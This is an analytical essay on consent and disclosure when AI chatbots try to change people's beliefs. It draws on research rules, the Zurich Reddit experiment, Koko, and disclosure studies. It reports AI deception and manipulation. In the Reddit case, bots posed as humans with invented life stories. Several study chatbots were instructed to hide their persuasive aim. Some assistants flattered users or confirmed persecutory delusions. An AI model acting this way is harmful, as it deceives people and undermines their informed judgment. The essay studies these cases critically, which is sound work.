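Consent is valid if the person is informed, is able to decide, and agrees voluntarily to what then happens. The US rule on research with human subjects, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), turns these conditions into instructions for researchers. They must normally tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding, including the purpose of the research, the foreseeable risks, and any alternatives that might suit them better.

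Most people who believe NASA faked the moon landing would want to know, before discussing it with a chatbot, that the chatbot has been instructed to change their minds. They might also want to know that some of its claims may be false, and that they could read an article instead.

People can be poorly informed about themselves too. Marshall imagines someone sitting at a public booth under a sign that calls the moon landing a hoax and invites others to change that person's mind. Despite this invitation, a skilled persuader could wrong the person by dismantling their whole worldview and ignoring evidence that the experience is devastating. The person may not have realized how much of their life depended on the belief. A deployer can't explain this on a consent form because it doesn't know either, so its chatbot needs to notice distress and ask whether to go on.

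Consent is voluntary only if people can refuse without losing something they are entitled to. An employer that required staff to talk with a vaccine chatbot would fail this condition, as would a company that built hidden persuasion into an assistant students need for homework. Payment is a milder pressure. Velez and colleagues paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations with the assistant, so someone who disliked its remarks about basic income had a small reason to keep using it.

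The US rule also lets people leave a study at any time. When a patient quits a drug trial, the drug's effects usually wear off, but someone who quits a conversation has already heard the arguments and may have changed their mind. A deployer could make the right to leave more useful by giving people a copy of the conversation and a good statement of the other side.

### Can people agree to arguments they haven't heard?

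A surgical patient can't follow the details of an operation, but she can judge the likely result by her own preferences, which the operation won't change. Persuasion is different because it can change the beliefs a person uses to judge the result. A deployer also can't describe the decisive argument in advance without making it. For example, if it explains to a believer how heat weakens steel so that he can decide whether to hear the argument, it has already made the argument to him.

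A man who is certain that NASA faked the moon landing could also see the invitation to talk with the chatbot as an offer to mislead him. His reasoning would follow a puzzle described by the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone who knows that a claim is true infers that any evidence against it must be misleading, and so seems to have a reason to avoid that evidence. If the man accepts the invitation anyway, he may expect to win the argument, in which case he has agreed to a debate but hardly to losing his belief.

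People can sometimes consent to persuasion. They often agree to a process without knowing how it will end, as when two neighbors take a dispute to an arbitrator or a student signs up for a philosophy course. They can still judge whether the process is fair, who is running it and whether they can leave.

Rational persuasion also gives people a second chance to refuse, because they can reject each argument when they hear it. Their initial consent therefore only has to cover listening. If a method bypasses their judgment, they have no second chance, so their initial consent has to cover the change of belief itself. This is why people should want to know much more before agreeing to hypnosis than before agreeing to a debate.

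A chatbot can weaken the second chance by making claims faster than people can consider them, so a deployer that asks people only to listen should also give them time to answer.

### What exactly has the person agreed to?

Suppose a mother believes that the HPV vaccine is dangerous. She might agree to any of the following:

- a conversation with the health service's chatbot
- a topic, the vaccine
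- a direction, which means letting the chatbot argue that the vaccine is safe
- a technique, such as evidence but no frightening stories about cancer patients
- a result, such as losing her fear of the vaccine

Agreeing to one of these doesn't mean agreeing to the next. A mother who wants to discuss the vaccine may expect a balanced account, and one who welcomes an argument hasn't agreed to flattery. Agreeing to the result is different because people can't adopt a belief just by deciding to. A mother can say she would like to be less afraid but can't promise to find the evidence convincing.

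The table shows how much three common agreements usually cover.

| | Terms-of-service click | Study consent form | Therapy agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Topic | No | Often in general terms | The problems the client brings |
| Direction | No | Sometimes withheld | Toward the client's goals, but not for each belief |
| Technique | No | Partly | Yes, in outline |
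| Result | No | No | A shared hope, such as less anxiety |

Clicking to accept terms of service is weak consent to persuasion because few people read the terms, users must accept them to use the product, and the company writes them before anyone knows what the conversations will be about. Adding a sentence about "content that may influence your views" wouldn't help much. The US research rule sets a stricter standard for open-ended consent, which it allows for future studies of stored data and tissue. Researchers must describe the kinds of study well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. Unless researchers will give participants the details of each study, they must also warn participants that they might have refused some of the studies if asked. The equivalent in an AI assistant's terms would be a warning that the assistant may argue against beliefs the user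 would rather keep.

Consent forms in persuasion studies vary in how much they disclose. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which is more than many deployers would say. But they didn't tell participants that the topic was basic income or that the assistant would argue against their own view. Participants had also agreed weeks before the persuasion began, so some may have forgotten the warning. A short notice can disclose more. In one condition of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants read just before the chat that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion" and would use facts, evidence and expert opinions.

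A therapy agreement covers the most. *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* (Pillay, 2025) combines the ethics codes of four US professional bodies. Clinicians must explain the goals and techniques of treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. They must treat consent as ongoing, and clients can withdraw it at any time. An app that asks for permission only at installation lacks this protection. Pillay adds that clinicians who use AI should say so, let clients opt out, and offer a human alternative where feasible.

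Even a detailed agreement can't limit the effects of persuasion to one topic. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, participants also believed less strongly in theories that the chatbot hadn't discussed. A deployer can't ask for consent to every such effect, but it can warn people that a conversation about one belief may affect others.

### "Talk me out of it if I relapse"

People sometimes consent in advance to persuasion they expect to resist later. A man who has left an online group that thinks the government staged the September 11 attacks might tell his assistant, "If I start believing this again, argue with me, even if I tell you not to." His consent is unusually specific because he has chosen the topic, the direction and the persuader.

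The difficulty comes when he returns to the theory and tells the assistant to stop, saying that he isn't relapsing and has found new evidence. Derek Parfit imagined a similar conflict. A young Russian socialist who will inherit a large estate signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise not to cancel it, even if he loses his ideals and asks her to. Years later he does ask, and it is hard to say whether she should keep her promise or do what he now wants.

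Advance consent is most convincing when the person has good reason to distrust their later judgment. A woman with bipolar disorder may know from several episodes that she spends recklessly during mania and regrets it afterwards. Her advance instructions are based on experience of a condition that comes and goes. The man who left the group doesn't have the same authority over his later self, because if he changes his mind about the facts, he may have learned something.

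A reasonable compromise is to treat the earlier instruction as permission to start a conversation, but not to make him continue it. The assistant could show him the message he wrote, remind him of the evidence that once convinced him, and ask what has changed. If he still wants to stop and seems able to decide, it should stop. The instruction would also work better with an expiry date and a trigger that doesn't depend on the assistant's opinion, such as him rejoining the group.

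Broad invitations need limits too. Marshall imagines a cousin who is about to drive to a white supremacist convention and dares you to stop him. Marshall doubts that the dare justifies hiding the cousin's keys, even given the harm the trip might do, and thinks you might owe him an apology afterwards.

### "They would have agreed"

A deployer can ask a chatbot's users for consent, so it shouldn't rely on the argument that they would have consented if they had understood the benefits. Doctors reason this way about unconscious patients because those patients can't answer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued more generally that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker kind of contract.

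The argument is also too easy to adjust by changing what the person is assumed to know. Nearly everyone would agree to lose a false belief if they already knew it was false, but the conspiracy believer disputes that his belief is false. A fair test is whether he would agree given his present beliefs and an honest description of the chatbot.

Researchers can test a deployer's assumption that users would consent by describing the whole procedure to similar people who won't take part and asking whether they would accept it. If most say no, the assumption was wrong. If 80% say yes, the result is more useful for planning a study than for justifying it, because the other 20% said no and the deployer can't tell which of its users agree with them.

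### Why later approval is weak evidence

Many people are glad that somebody once changed their mind, but asking users afterwards whether they approve is an unreliable test of consent, because being persuaded tends to make people approve of the persuasion. A woman who stops believing that a vaccine is dangerous after talking to a chatbot will probably be pleased to have lost a mistaken belief. If the chatbot had instead talked her into a false belief, she would think it was true and might be just as pleased.

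Approval is useful evidence only if it is more common after good persuasion than after bad. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has improved someone's beliefs. If people approve 90% of the time after an improvement and 85% of the time after a change for the worse (these numbers are invented), approval raises that chance to only about 51%.

Users seem to approve of some conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Among the conversations users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who sent personal messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me."

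Waiting before asking people whether they endorse a change gives temporary enthusiasm time to fade. It doesn't help with lasting changes, such as those that Teng and colleagues may have produced in people's moral judgments, because people whose values really have changed will judge the change by their new values.

An independent check should give people information that the persuader didn't control. The deployer could show users the chatbot's instructions, have an outside fact-checker mark any false claims, let a knowledgeable critic reply to its arguments, and then ask users whether they still approve of the change in their beliefs. If this lowered approval to 80% after good changes and 30% after bad ones, a user's approval would raise the probability that the change was good from 50% to about 73%.

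Another check is to ask people beforehand what they want to achieve. A depressed user might say she wants to sleep better and see her friends again. Whether she does is better evidence than her opinion of the chatbot, because she chose these goals before the chatbot could influence her.

Disapproval is usually more informative than approval. If someone accepts the chatbot's conclusion but objects to how it persuaded them, the persuasion can't easily explain the objection. But approval given afterward isn't consent, even when it is well informed. A homeowner may forgive a neighbor who let himself in to fix a leak, but the neighbor still entered without permission.

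### Agreeing to be deceived

In authorized deception, people agree in advance that someone may mislead them about part of what follows. Poker players do this every time they sit down to play. They accept that other players may lie about their cards, but not that someone may steal their belongings.

US research rules use this idea to exempt some low-risk studies from the usual requirements. The exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults, which must be brief, harmless and unlikely to do lasting damage. The researchers must also have no reason to think that people will find them offensive or embarrassing. A study that deceives people about its nature or purposes qualifies only if they agree to take part after learning that the researchers will mislead them or leave them unaware of these things.

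SACHRP, a committee that advises the US government on research ethics, argues in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that ethics review would add little protection in such studies, because the risk is low and the advance agreement respects people's autonomy.

The rule allows some other deception. An ethics board can waive or change the consent requirements if the risk is minimal, the research couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and the waiver or change won't harm people's rights or welfare. When appropriate, researchers must also give participants more information afterwards.

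Researchers can get people's consent to withhold information without revealing what it is. Brown University instructs researchers to tell participants that they won't learn about some parts of the study until it ends. But the University of Arizona (2022) says researchers shouldn't deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part.

That limit is hard to meet when researchers hide an aim to persuade. Many conspiracy believers might decline to talk with a chatbot if they knew it was meant to change their minds. If so, researchers may not hide that aim, even from people who have agreed in general to be deceived. The exemption also fits debunking poorly because the researchers hope for a lasting change, which a believer may regard as damage.

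The Swedish therapy trial shows authorized deception about a narrower matter, the source of written feedback. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups. Four groups did a nine-week online program with feedback from either a human therapist or an AI whose messages a psychologist reviewed. The researchers told two of these groups the true source and the other two the opposite. Of the remaining groups, one did the program without feedback and the other waited.

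Every participant had explicitly acknowledged that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. They knew they were getting therapy for social anxiety, so the deception concerned who wrote the messages, not their purpose. But of the 44 people who received AI feedback and thought it was human, 21 had said beforehand that they would prefer a human. Their agreement makes the deception easier to defend, since the recruitment had mentioned AI and they could have declined.

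Neither the actual source of the feedback nor what participants were told about it had a detectable effect on their symptoms. At the end, people told that a human wrote the feedback differed from those told it was AI by less than one point on a 68-point scale. But the researchers had planned for 480 participants, and only about half of those in the feedback groups completed the final questionnaire. The margin of error was about five points in either direction, so the trial could have missed an important difference. People who got feedback also did no better than those who used the program alone, and if the feedback itself matters little, its source may matter little too.

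The deception only partly worked. On a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), people who had been told that their feedback came from a human rated it 46.5 on average, while those told it came from AI rated it 26.5. Telling people that they might be misled may have made them suspicious, which is a drawback of asking for their consent.

These results don't justify a clinic hiding its use of AI, because if beliefs about the source don't affect recovery, honesty does no harm to patients who take part. A clinic might still be tempted to hide it to avoid losing potential patients. Before treatment, 74% of the people screened rated the program as more credible with human feedback, so an honest clinic might attract fewer of them.

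Afterwards, Hlynsson and colleagues offered to reveal to all participants the source of their feedback, and about 20% accepted. The others may not have cared, already guessed, lost interest in the study, or preferred not to find out that a kind message came from software. Their silence doesn't show that they approved of the deception, and it left some of them with a false belief that the researchers could have corrected.

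### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to take part, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments without disclosing that they were AI. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed an archive of 1,532 of these comments in *How Far Did They Go?*. In 43%, the AI claimed a personal identity or background, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. For some comments, another model had first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

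*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports how the researchers defended their study. They called the setting ethical because people there ask for arguments against their views. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university agreed that the project yielded important insights and called the risks minimal.

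Users of the forum had agreed to a conversation, a topic and a direction of persuasion, which is more than participants in the standard conspiracy experiment had agreed to. But they hadn't agreed to the technique. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and asking for counterarguments doesn't mean agreeing to be told invented life stories. One account posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and another as a survivor of statutory rape. Readers would naturally treat such stories as testimony, so the AI was giving them false evidence.

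The claim that disclosure was unfeasible explains why the researchers wanted secrecy, but it doesn't show that users accepted the secrecy. In a post reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the forum's moderators wrote that they would have declined if the researchers had asked. They also said the researchers switched from values-based arguments to personalized ones without consulting the ethics commission again. The commission later gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

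According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee recommended changes to the experiment beforehand, but its decisions weren't binding. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

The models' instructions falsely stated that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data," iAfrica reports. A model usually can't check such a statement, so a deployer's claim that users have consented shouldn't count as their permission. A record that the user created and can cancel would be better evidence.

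The draft results also illustrate why later approval is weak evidence of consent. Users marked the AI's comments as having changed their view three to six times as often as human comments. They believed they were giving credit for an honest exchange with a person, but sometimes the commenter was an AI posing as one.

Some of the harm fell on the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. No individual user could have consented to that risk for everyone else, so the researchers needed to ask the moderators as well.

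### Koko and the user agreement

Koko is a service where people ask other users for emotional support. According to Gizmodo, the company let helpers generate a reply with OpenAI's GPT-3 and then edit, send or reject it. In January 2023, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received support this way. This was a deliberate attempt to change how people felt, though the aim was to comfort them rather than change a particular belief.

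Critics objected that Koko had experimented on people in distress without their consent. According to Gizmodo Australia, Morris replied that the company had explained the AI when users joined and that each message carried a note saying it was written with "Koko Bot". Morris also believed the test was exempt from the usual consent requirements. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports another defense, that users had signed the standard user agreement.

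A human helper chose to send each Koko message, and if the explanation was clear, Koko was also much more open than the Reddit experiment. But Kowatek's *ChatGPT used by mental health tech app in AI experiment with users* reports that the note didn't explain what Koko Bot was. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*, Morris first wrote that people rated the AI messages more highly, but that the support stopped working once they learned a machine had written them. That account is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had known all along, unless many had seen the note without understanding it.

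The larger problem is that people had no good way to refuse. Kowatek reports that they could opt out only by not reading the message. Someone who had just asked for help would have had to give up that help to avoid the AI. A button to request a reply written entirely by a person would have solved this and done more for consent than a longer user agreement.

### People who can't decide for themselves

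A person is able to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, see how it applies to them, weigh it and express a choice. Clinicians judge this separately for each decision, so someone may be able to manage their money but unable to consent to a treatment.

A false or strange belief isn't enough to show that someone can't decide for themselves. If it were, a deployer could declare every conspiracy believer incompetent and never ask for their consent.

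US research rules generally require a parent's permission before researchers study a child, and the child's own agreement if the child is old enough. These rules work well for a chatbot that helps an anxious eight-year-old question her fears, but less well when the parent and child disagree, as they might if a father asked for a chatbot to talk his 16-year-old daughter back into the family's religion. His permission shouldn't be enough, because she can understand what he wants and has her own stake in what she believes. She should know the chatbot's aim and be able to end the conversation.

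Delusions raise a different problem because they may include the chatbot. If a man thinks that his neighbors send him threats through the television and that the chatbot works for them, he can't weigh its offer of help, because he sees it as an enemy. The chatbot still shouldn't confirm his belief. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the AI did this, endorsing users' stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED".

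The AI can say openly that it sees no evidence of the threats, acknowledge that he is frightened, and encourage him to contact a doctor or someone he trusts. A longer effort to change the belief should involve a clinician and, if he can't decide about treatment, whoever has legal authority to decide for him. Secrecy would be especially harmful here, because discovering a hidden plan to change his mind would seem to prove him right.

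In a crisis, there may be no time to ask for consent. If a user writes that she is going to kill herself tonight, a chatbot doesn't need permission to urge her to wait and call for help. Mill thought it acceptable to pull a man back from an unsafe bridge when there was no time to warn him, because he presumably didn't want to fall into the river. The comparison is imperfect because she says she wants to die, but many people in a suicidal crisis feel differently once it passes. Keeping her alive gives her the chance to decide later. This reasoning justifies persuading her about the immediate danger, but not about her marriage or her religion.

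Deployers often won't know which users are in these situations. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of the conversations they studied. At that rate, an assistant with 3 million conversations a day would have about 10,000 that show such signs. Trials offer limited guidance because researchers often exclude severely vulnerable people. Hlynsson and colleagues, for example, turned away applicants with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide.

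### Asking during the conversation

A chatbot can avoid many problems with consent given in advance by asking for it when the belief comes up. Suppose a student wants help with a physics assignment and mentions believing that NASA faked the moon landing. The chatbot can say in a sentence that the evidence shows the landing was real, because honest disagreement doesn't need permission. Before going further, it could ask, "Would you like to go through the evidence? I'd be trying to change your mind." If the student says yes, he has agreed to the topic and direction of the persuasion just before it starts.

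The wording of the question affects how easy it is to refuse. Saying no to "Are you open to the facts?" sounds closed-minded, while "Would you like that, or shall we get back to your assignment?" gives him an easy way to decline. The chatbot could also offer a choice of techniques, such as presenting counterevidence or asking questions that help him examine his own reasons, since someone who doesn't want a lecture might still enjoy the questions.

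Consent to being persuaded shouldn't last indefinitely. If the conversation moves from the moon landing to whether the student should trust the government at all, the chatbot should ask again. A refusal should last longer than consent, because if the chatbot repeats the offer every day, it starts to wear the student down, and Davis's objection to persuading people against their will applies.

A deployer can turn even the request for consent into a persuasive technique. It might test hundreds of versions of the request and find that more people agree just after the chatbot has praised them. Using one plain, published wording would reduce this problem. Some users will also say yes to be polite or to get on with their task, and a visible way to stop the persuasion would help them.

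A parent with a dangerous misconception about vaccines may say no when a health service's chatbot asks if it can try to change her mind. The chatbot will then have to drop the subject unless she raises it again. The health service can still publish its evidence, answer her questions honestly and ask her doctor to talk to her.

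## What should be disclosed, and does disclosure defeat the purpose?

Telling people that they are talking to an AI usually does not make the AI less persuasive. In experiments on political topics, telling them that it was trying to change their minds cut its effect roughly in half, but in an experiment on conspiracy theories, a plain statement of this aim made no substantial difference. The notices that weakened persuasion most also mentioned concealment, manipulation or bias, so an honest deployer's notice may weaken it less.

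### What a deployer could disclose

Identity disclosure means telling users that they are talking to an AI. Intent disclosure means telling them that the AI aims to change their minds, and in which direction. A deployer could also explain how the AI will try to persuade them, on whose behalf, and what personal data it will use. The table shows why each of the three ethical views might require each item.

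| What users learn | Autonomy-based views | Outcome-based views | Procedural views |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | Needed to judge its testimony | Needed if hiding it would damage trust | Needed to know what to complain about |
| It aims to persuade | Needed to refuse or stay on guard | Needed unless secrecy clearly does more good | Needed for publicity |
| The direction | Needed to see what it might leave out | Helps users catch the deployer's mistakes | Needed to challenge the choice of target |
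| The method | Needed if it works other than by giving reasons | Helps outsiders check for harm | Needed in public, but not on every screen |
| On whose behalf | Needed if the deployer has a stake | Helps users decide how far to trust it | Needed so that somebody answers for it |
| Personal data used | Needed if it shapes the arguments | Needed if its use could harm people | Needed because using it takes permission |

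On autonomy-based views, the aim and direction of the persuasion are the most important things to disclose, because people listen differently when they know someone has selected the arguments. Disclosing the method matters more when users can't see it for themselves. Anyone can tell that a chatbot is presenting facts, but few would guess that it praises their independence of mind to make them less defensive.

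The views conflict most over whether to disclose the deployer's name. Suppose some parents distrust the health service so much that they would close any chatbot carrying its name. Someone who cares only about outcomes might leave the name out so that those parents get accurate information. A defender of the procedural view can't accept this, because parents who don't know who runs the chatbot can't hold anyone responsible for it.

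Few people will read all six items before a chat. A deployer could put the aim, the direction and its own name in a short notice, publish the full instructions on a separate page, and have the chatbot answer honestly when users ask about the rest.

### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues had 955 people talk briefly with GPT-4o, which argued against a belief each person held, either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. They told some people it was an AI and others that it was an "expert." Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and what people were told made no significant difference.

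Afterwards, 45% of the "expert" group described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result was the same when the researchers excluded people who had detected the AI.

Labels didn't matter much for written messages either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert, or nobody. The messages moved support by about 10 points on average, and this effect did not differ significantly between the labels. However, older participants responded less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

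Labels have more effect on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on social media posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A realistic picture stops being evidence that something happened once people learn that an AI made it, but an argument about rent control can be sound whoever wrote it.

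Health may be an exception. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a final sample of 554 British and American adults with negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine. Some discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with what they knew was an AI. Others talked with the same model but thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a human. People also thought the supposed human was more neutral than the AI.

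The true difference could be smaller, because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This may have left a more trusting group to compare with everyone who got the AI label. They suggest that their result differs from Boissin's because health feels more personal and because people have become warier of AI. According to Dolan's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (2025), Boissin had cautioned that the source might still matter in other settings.

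A vaccine chatbot may therefore be less effective if parents are told that it is an AI. But the health service could avoid that loss only by pretending the chatbot is human. If parents would rather talk to a person, the service can offer them a nurse.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested both kinds of disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They ran the experiment in July 2026, days before the EU began requiring that people be told they are talking to an AI. In it, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot. The researchers chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive.

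All participants talked with the same chatbot, which the researchers presented as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They had instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. It had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it couldn't adjust its arguments to the notice.

One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card saying their partner was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group's card added that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion," named the position it would argue for, and quoted part of its instructions. Their banner repeated that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion.

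| | No notice | Identity disclosure | Intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the policy, in points | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| People who openly disagreed during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Feeling deceived, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

After adjusting for people's starting views, the researchers estimated that intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points, with a margin of error putting the reduction between 4.4 and 9.2. They estimated a reduction on all 60 issues. About a fifth of the people given the disclosure didn't correctly recall it afterwards, so the effect on those who took it in was probably larger.

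By contrast, disclosing the AI's identity gave people almost no new information. Even in the group that saw no notice, 98% said they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a notice.

Compared with the identity group, people who knew the chatbot's aim rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. They also reported thinking of more counterarguments and felt colder toward the chatbot, but they weren't significantly angrier. They sent slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

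They also judged the campaign more harshly. On seven-point scales, they rated its methods 0.34 points less acceptable, and their support for penalties against it was 0.35 points higher. Identity disclosure had no such effect. Openness about its methods might damage a deployer's reputation as well as its results, but the other two groups met the same campaign and judged it less harshly only because they didn't know what it was doing.

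### What would an honest persuader lose?

The intent card also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim during the conversation. This goes beyond ordinary disclosure, because a person who learns that a speaker was told to conceal its purpose has good reason to doubt everything else it says. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of revealing the aim, the method and the concealment.

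An honest deployer would have no concealment to reveal, so disclosure might reduce its effect by less than half. Testing this would require a group that the experiment lacked, in which the chatbot is not told to hide its aim and the card gives only the aim, the direction and the method. If anyone asked the chatbot whether it was trying to persuade them, it would say yes.

Removing the instruction might also change how the chatbot argues, so the researchers would need another group to talk with the revised chatbot without seeing a card. If the people who saw the honest card shifted by about 13 points, the concealment would explain most of the original loss. If they shifted by about 6, people would be reacting to the aim itself. With around 500 people in each group, as in the original, the experiment would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 3.4 points, half the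 loss.

A card that names a sponsor would also be worth testing. The original participants knew only that "a campaign" was behind the chatbot. They might have reacted differently to a cancer charity than to a property developer.

### Why similar warnings have different effects

Other experiments suggest that concealment isn't the whole explanation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) describes two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. An AI tried to change participants' views on housing policy in the first and on one of 15 political questions in the second. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

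Across the two experiments, the warnings reduced the shift in people's views by 48%. The warnings didn't mention any instruction to hide the aim. In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the AI would take, but this had no detectable further effect. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, and the more specific one reduced it by 3.5. People's trust in generative AI as a whole didn't fall significantly.

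Suggesting that an AI has a partisan bias can also make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. It reduced the correction's effect by 28%, and a milder version reduced it by 23%. Both reduced it significantly more than a general reminder that AI systems can be biased.

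Warnings about flattery were less successful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, which treats whatever the user did as justified. Some of them saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." These people trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective, but they were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make amends.

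The table compares these results with those from the version of *Just the Facts* in which people knew the AI would try to change their minds.

| Topic | What people learned beforehand | Change in the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| British policies | It has instructions to change your opinion and to hide this | About −50% |
| American politics | AI can persuade or manipulate, and may be selective | About −48% |
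| Economic misconceptions | It may be biased against your party | −23% to −28% |
| Conspiracy theories | It will try to change your mind | No substantial change |
| Personal conflicts | It may agree with you even when you are wrong | No detectable change |

Part of the difference probably comes from the wording. "It will try to change your mind" describes what any debating partner does, whereas "manipulate" and "biased" are accusations, which give people more reason to resist.

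The topic matters as well. Someone who is on guard can usually think of good arguments for the other side of a housing policy debate, but will find fewer that survive a reply when defending the claim that the moon landing was faked. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently when an AI is correcting factual beliefs. Openness may still have made the debunking chatbot less effective, since *Just the Facts* could have missed a moderate drop.

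Flattery may still work after a warning because, unlike an argument, it gives people nothing to refute. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy works partly by making people feel understood, and their labels didn't reduce that feeling. People may also assume that a warning about flattery applies to someone else.

A simpler possibility is that the sycophantic chatbot had only a small influence, so a label could have removed a good part of it without producing a difference large enough to detect. The researchers couldn't measure that influence because everyone in the experiment talked with the chatbot.

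### Is the lost persuasion a real loss?

Suppose disclosure halves a chatbot's effect on people's beliefs about some topic. The lost half may be persuasion they would have refused if they had known about it, or suspicion may be making them reject good evidence.

The British experiment gives the first interpretation some support. People who knew the chatbot's aim kept talking to it, but they disagreed more often and looked for flaws in its arguments. People ordinarily defend their opinions this way, and the other participants had less reason to do so because they didn't know anyone was trying to persuade them. If the first interpretation is right, a deployer that hides its aim gains those extra points by keeping people from using their judgment as they would have wanted to.

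However, resisting an argument is different from refusing to hear it. The researchers paid participants and required at least two rounds of conversation. Only ten people in the intent group quit between seeing the card and starting the chat, compared with five in the identity group. Outside an experiment, many more might close the window, which would show more directly what they were willing to accept.

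Defenders of the second interpretation can point to the quality of the evidence the chatbots presented. An automated fact-checker rated 95.7% of the British chatbot's claims as accurate, so most of what people resisted was true. In the American experiment on economics, the researchers told ChatGPT to defend the consensus among academic economists without deceiving anyone or inventing evidence. Among people who had strongly held a misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning.

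That warning contained nothing about whether tax cuts pay for themselves. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who read it argued more with the chatbot, as one would expect if the warning had stirred their party loyalty. Some of them probably rejected a correction they would otherwise have accepted.

But it can be reasonable to give true facts less weight after learning why someone chose them. Suppose there are ten equally important facts about a policy. A neutral speaker picks five at random, and all five favor it. If the ten facts were evenly split, the chance of this would be 1 in 252. If nine of the ten favored the policy, the chance would be one half. Five favorable facts from a neutral speaker are therefore strong evidence that most of the facts favor the policy.

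A persuader would pick five favorable facts whether or not the rest of the evidence was favorable. Each fact is still some evidence, but the selection no longer indicates what the rest of the evidence supports. Someone who mistakes the persuader for a neutral speaker will give the facts too much weight, even if every claim is true.

For this reason, the first interpretation seems more convincing for contested policies. A shift of almost 13 points after hearing only one side may well be too large, and the informed group's 6 points may be closer to what the evidence justified. The second interpretation is more convincing when nearly all the evidence favors one conclusion, because people who discount that evidence move away from the truth. However, limited evidence from conspiracy theories suggests that plain disclosure may also reduce persuasion least in such cases. A chatbot can reduce the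 problem by presenting the best evidence for the other side, which gives suspicious users less reason to assume it is hiding something.

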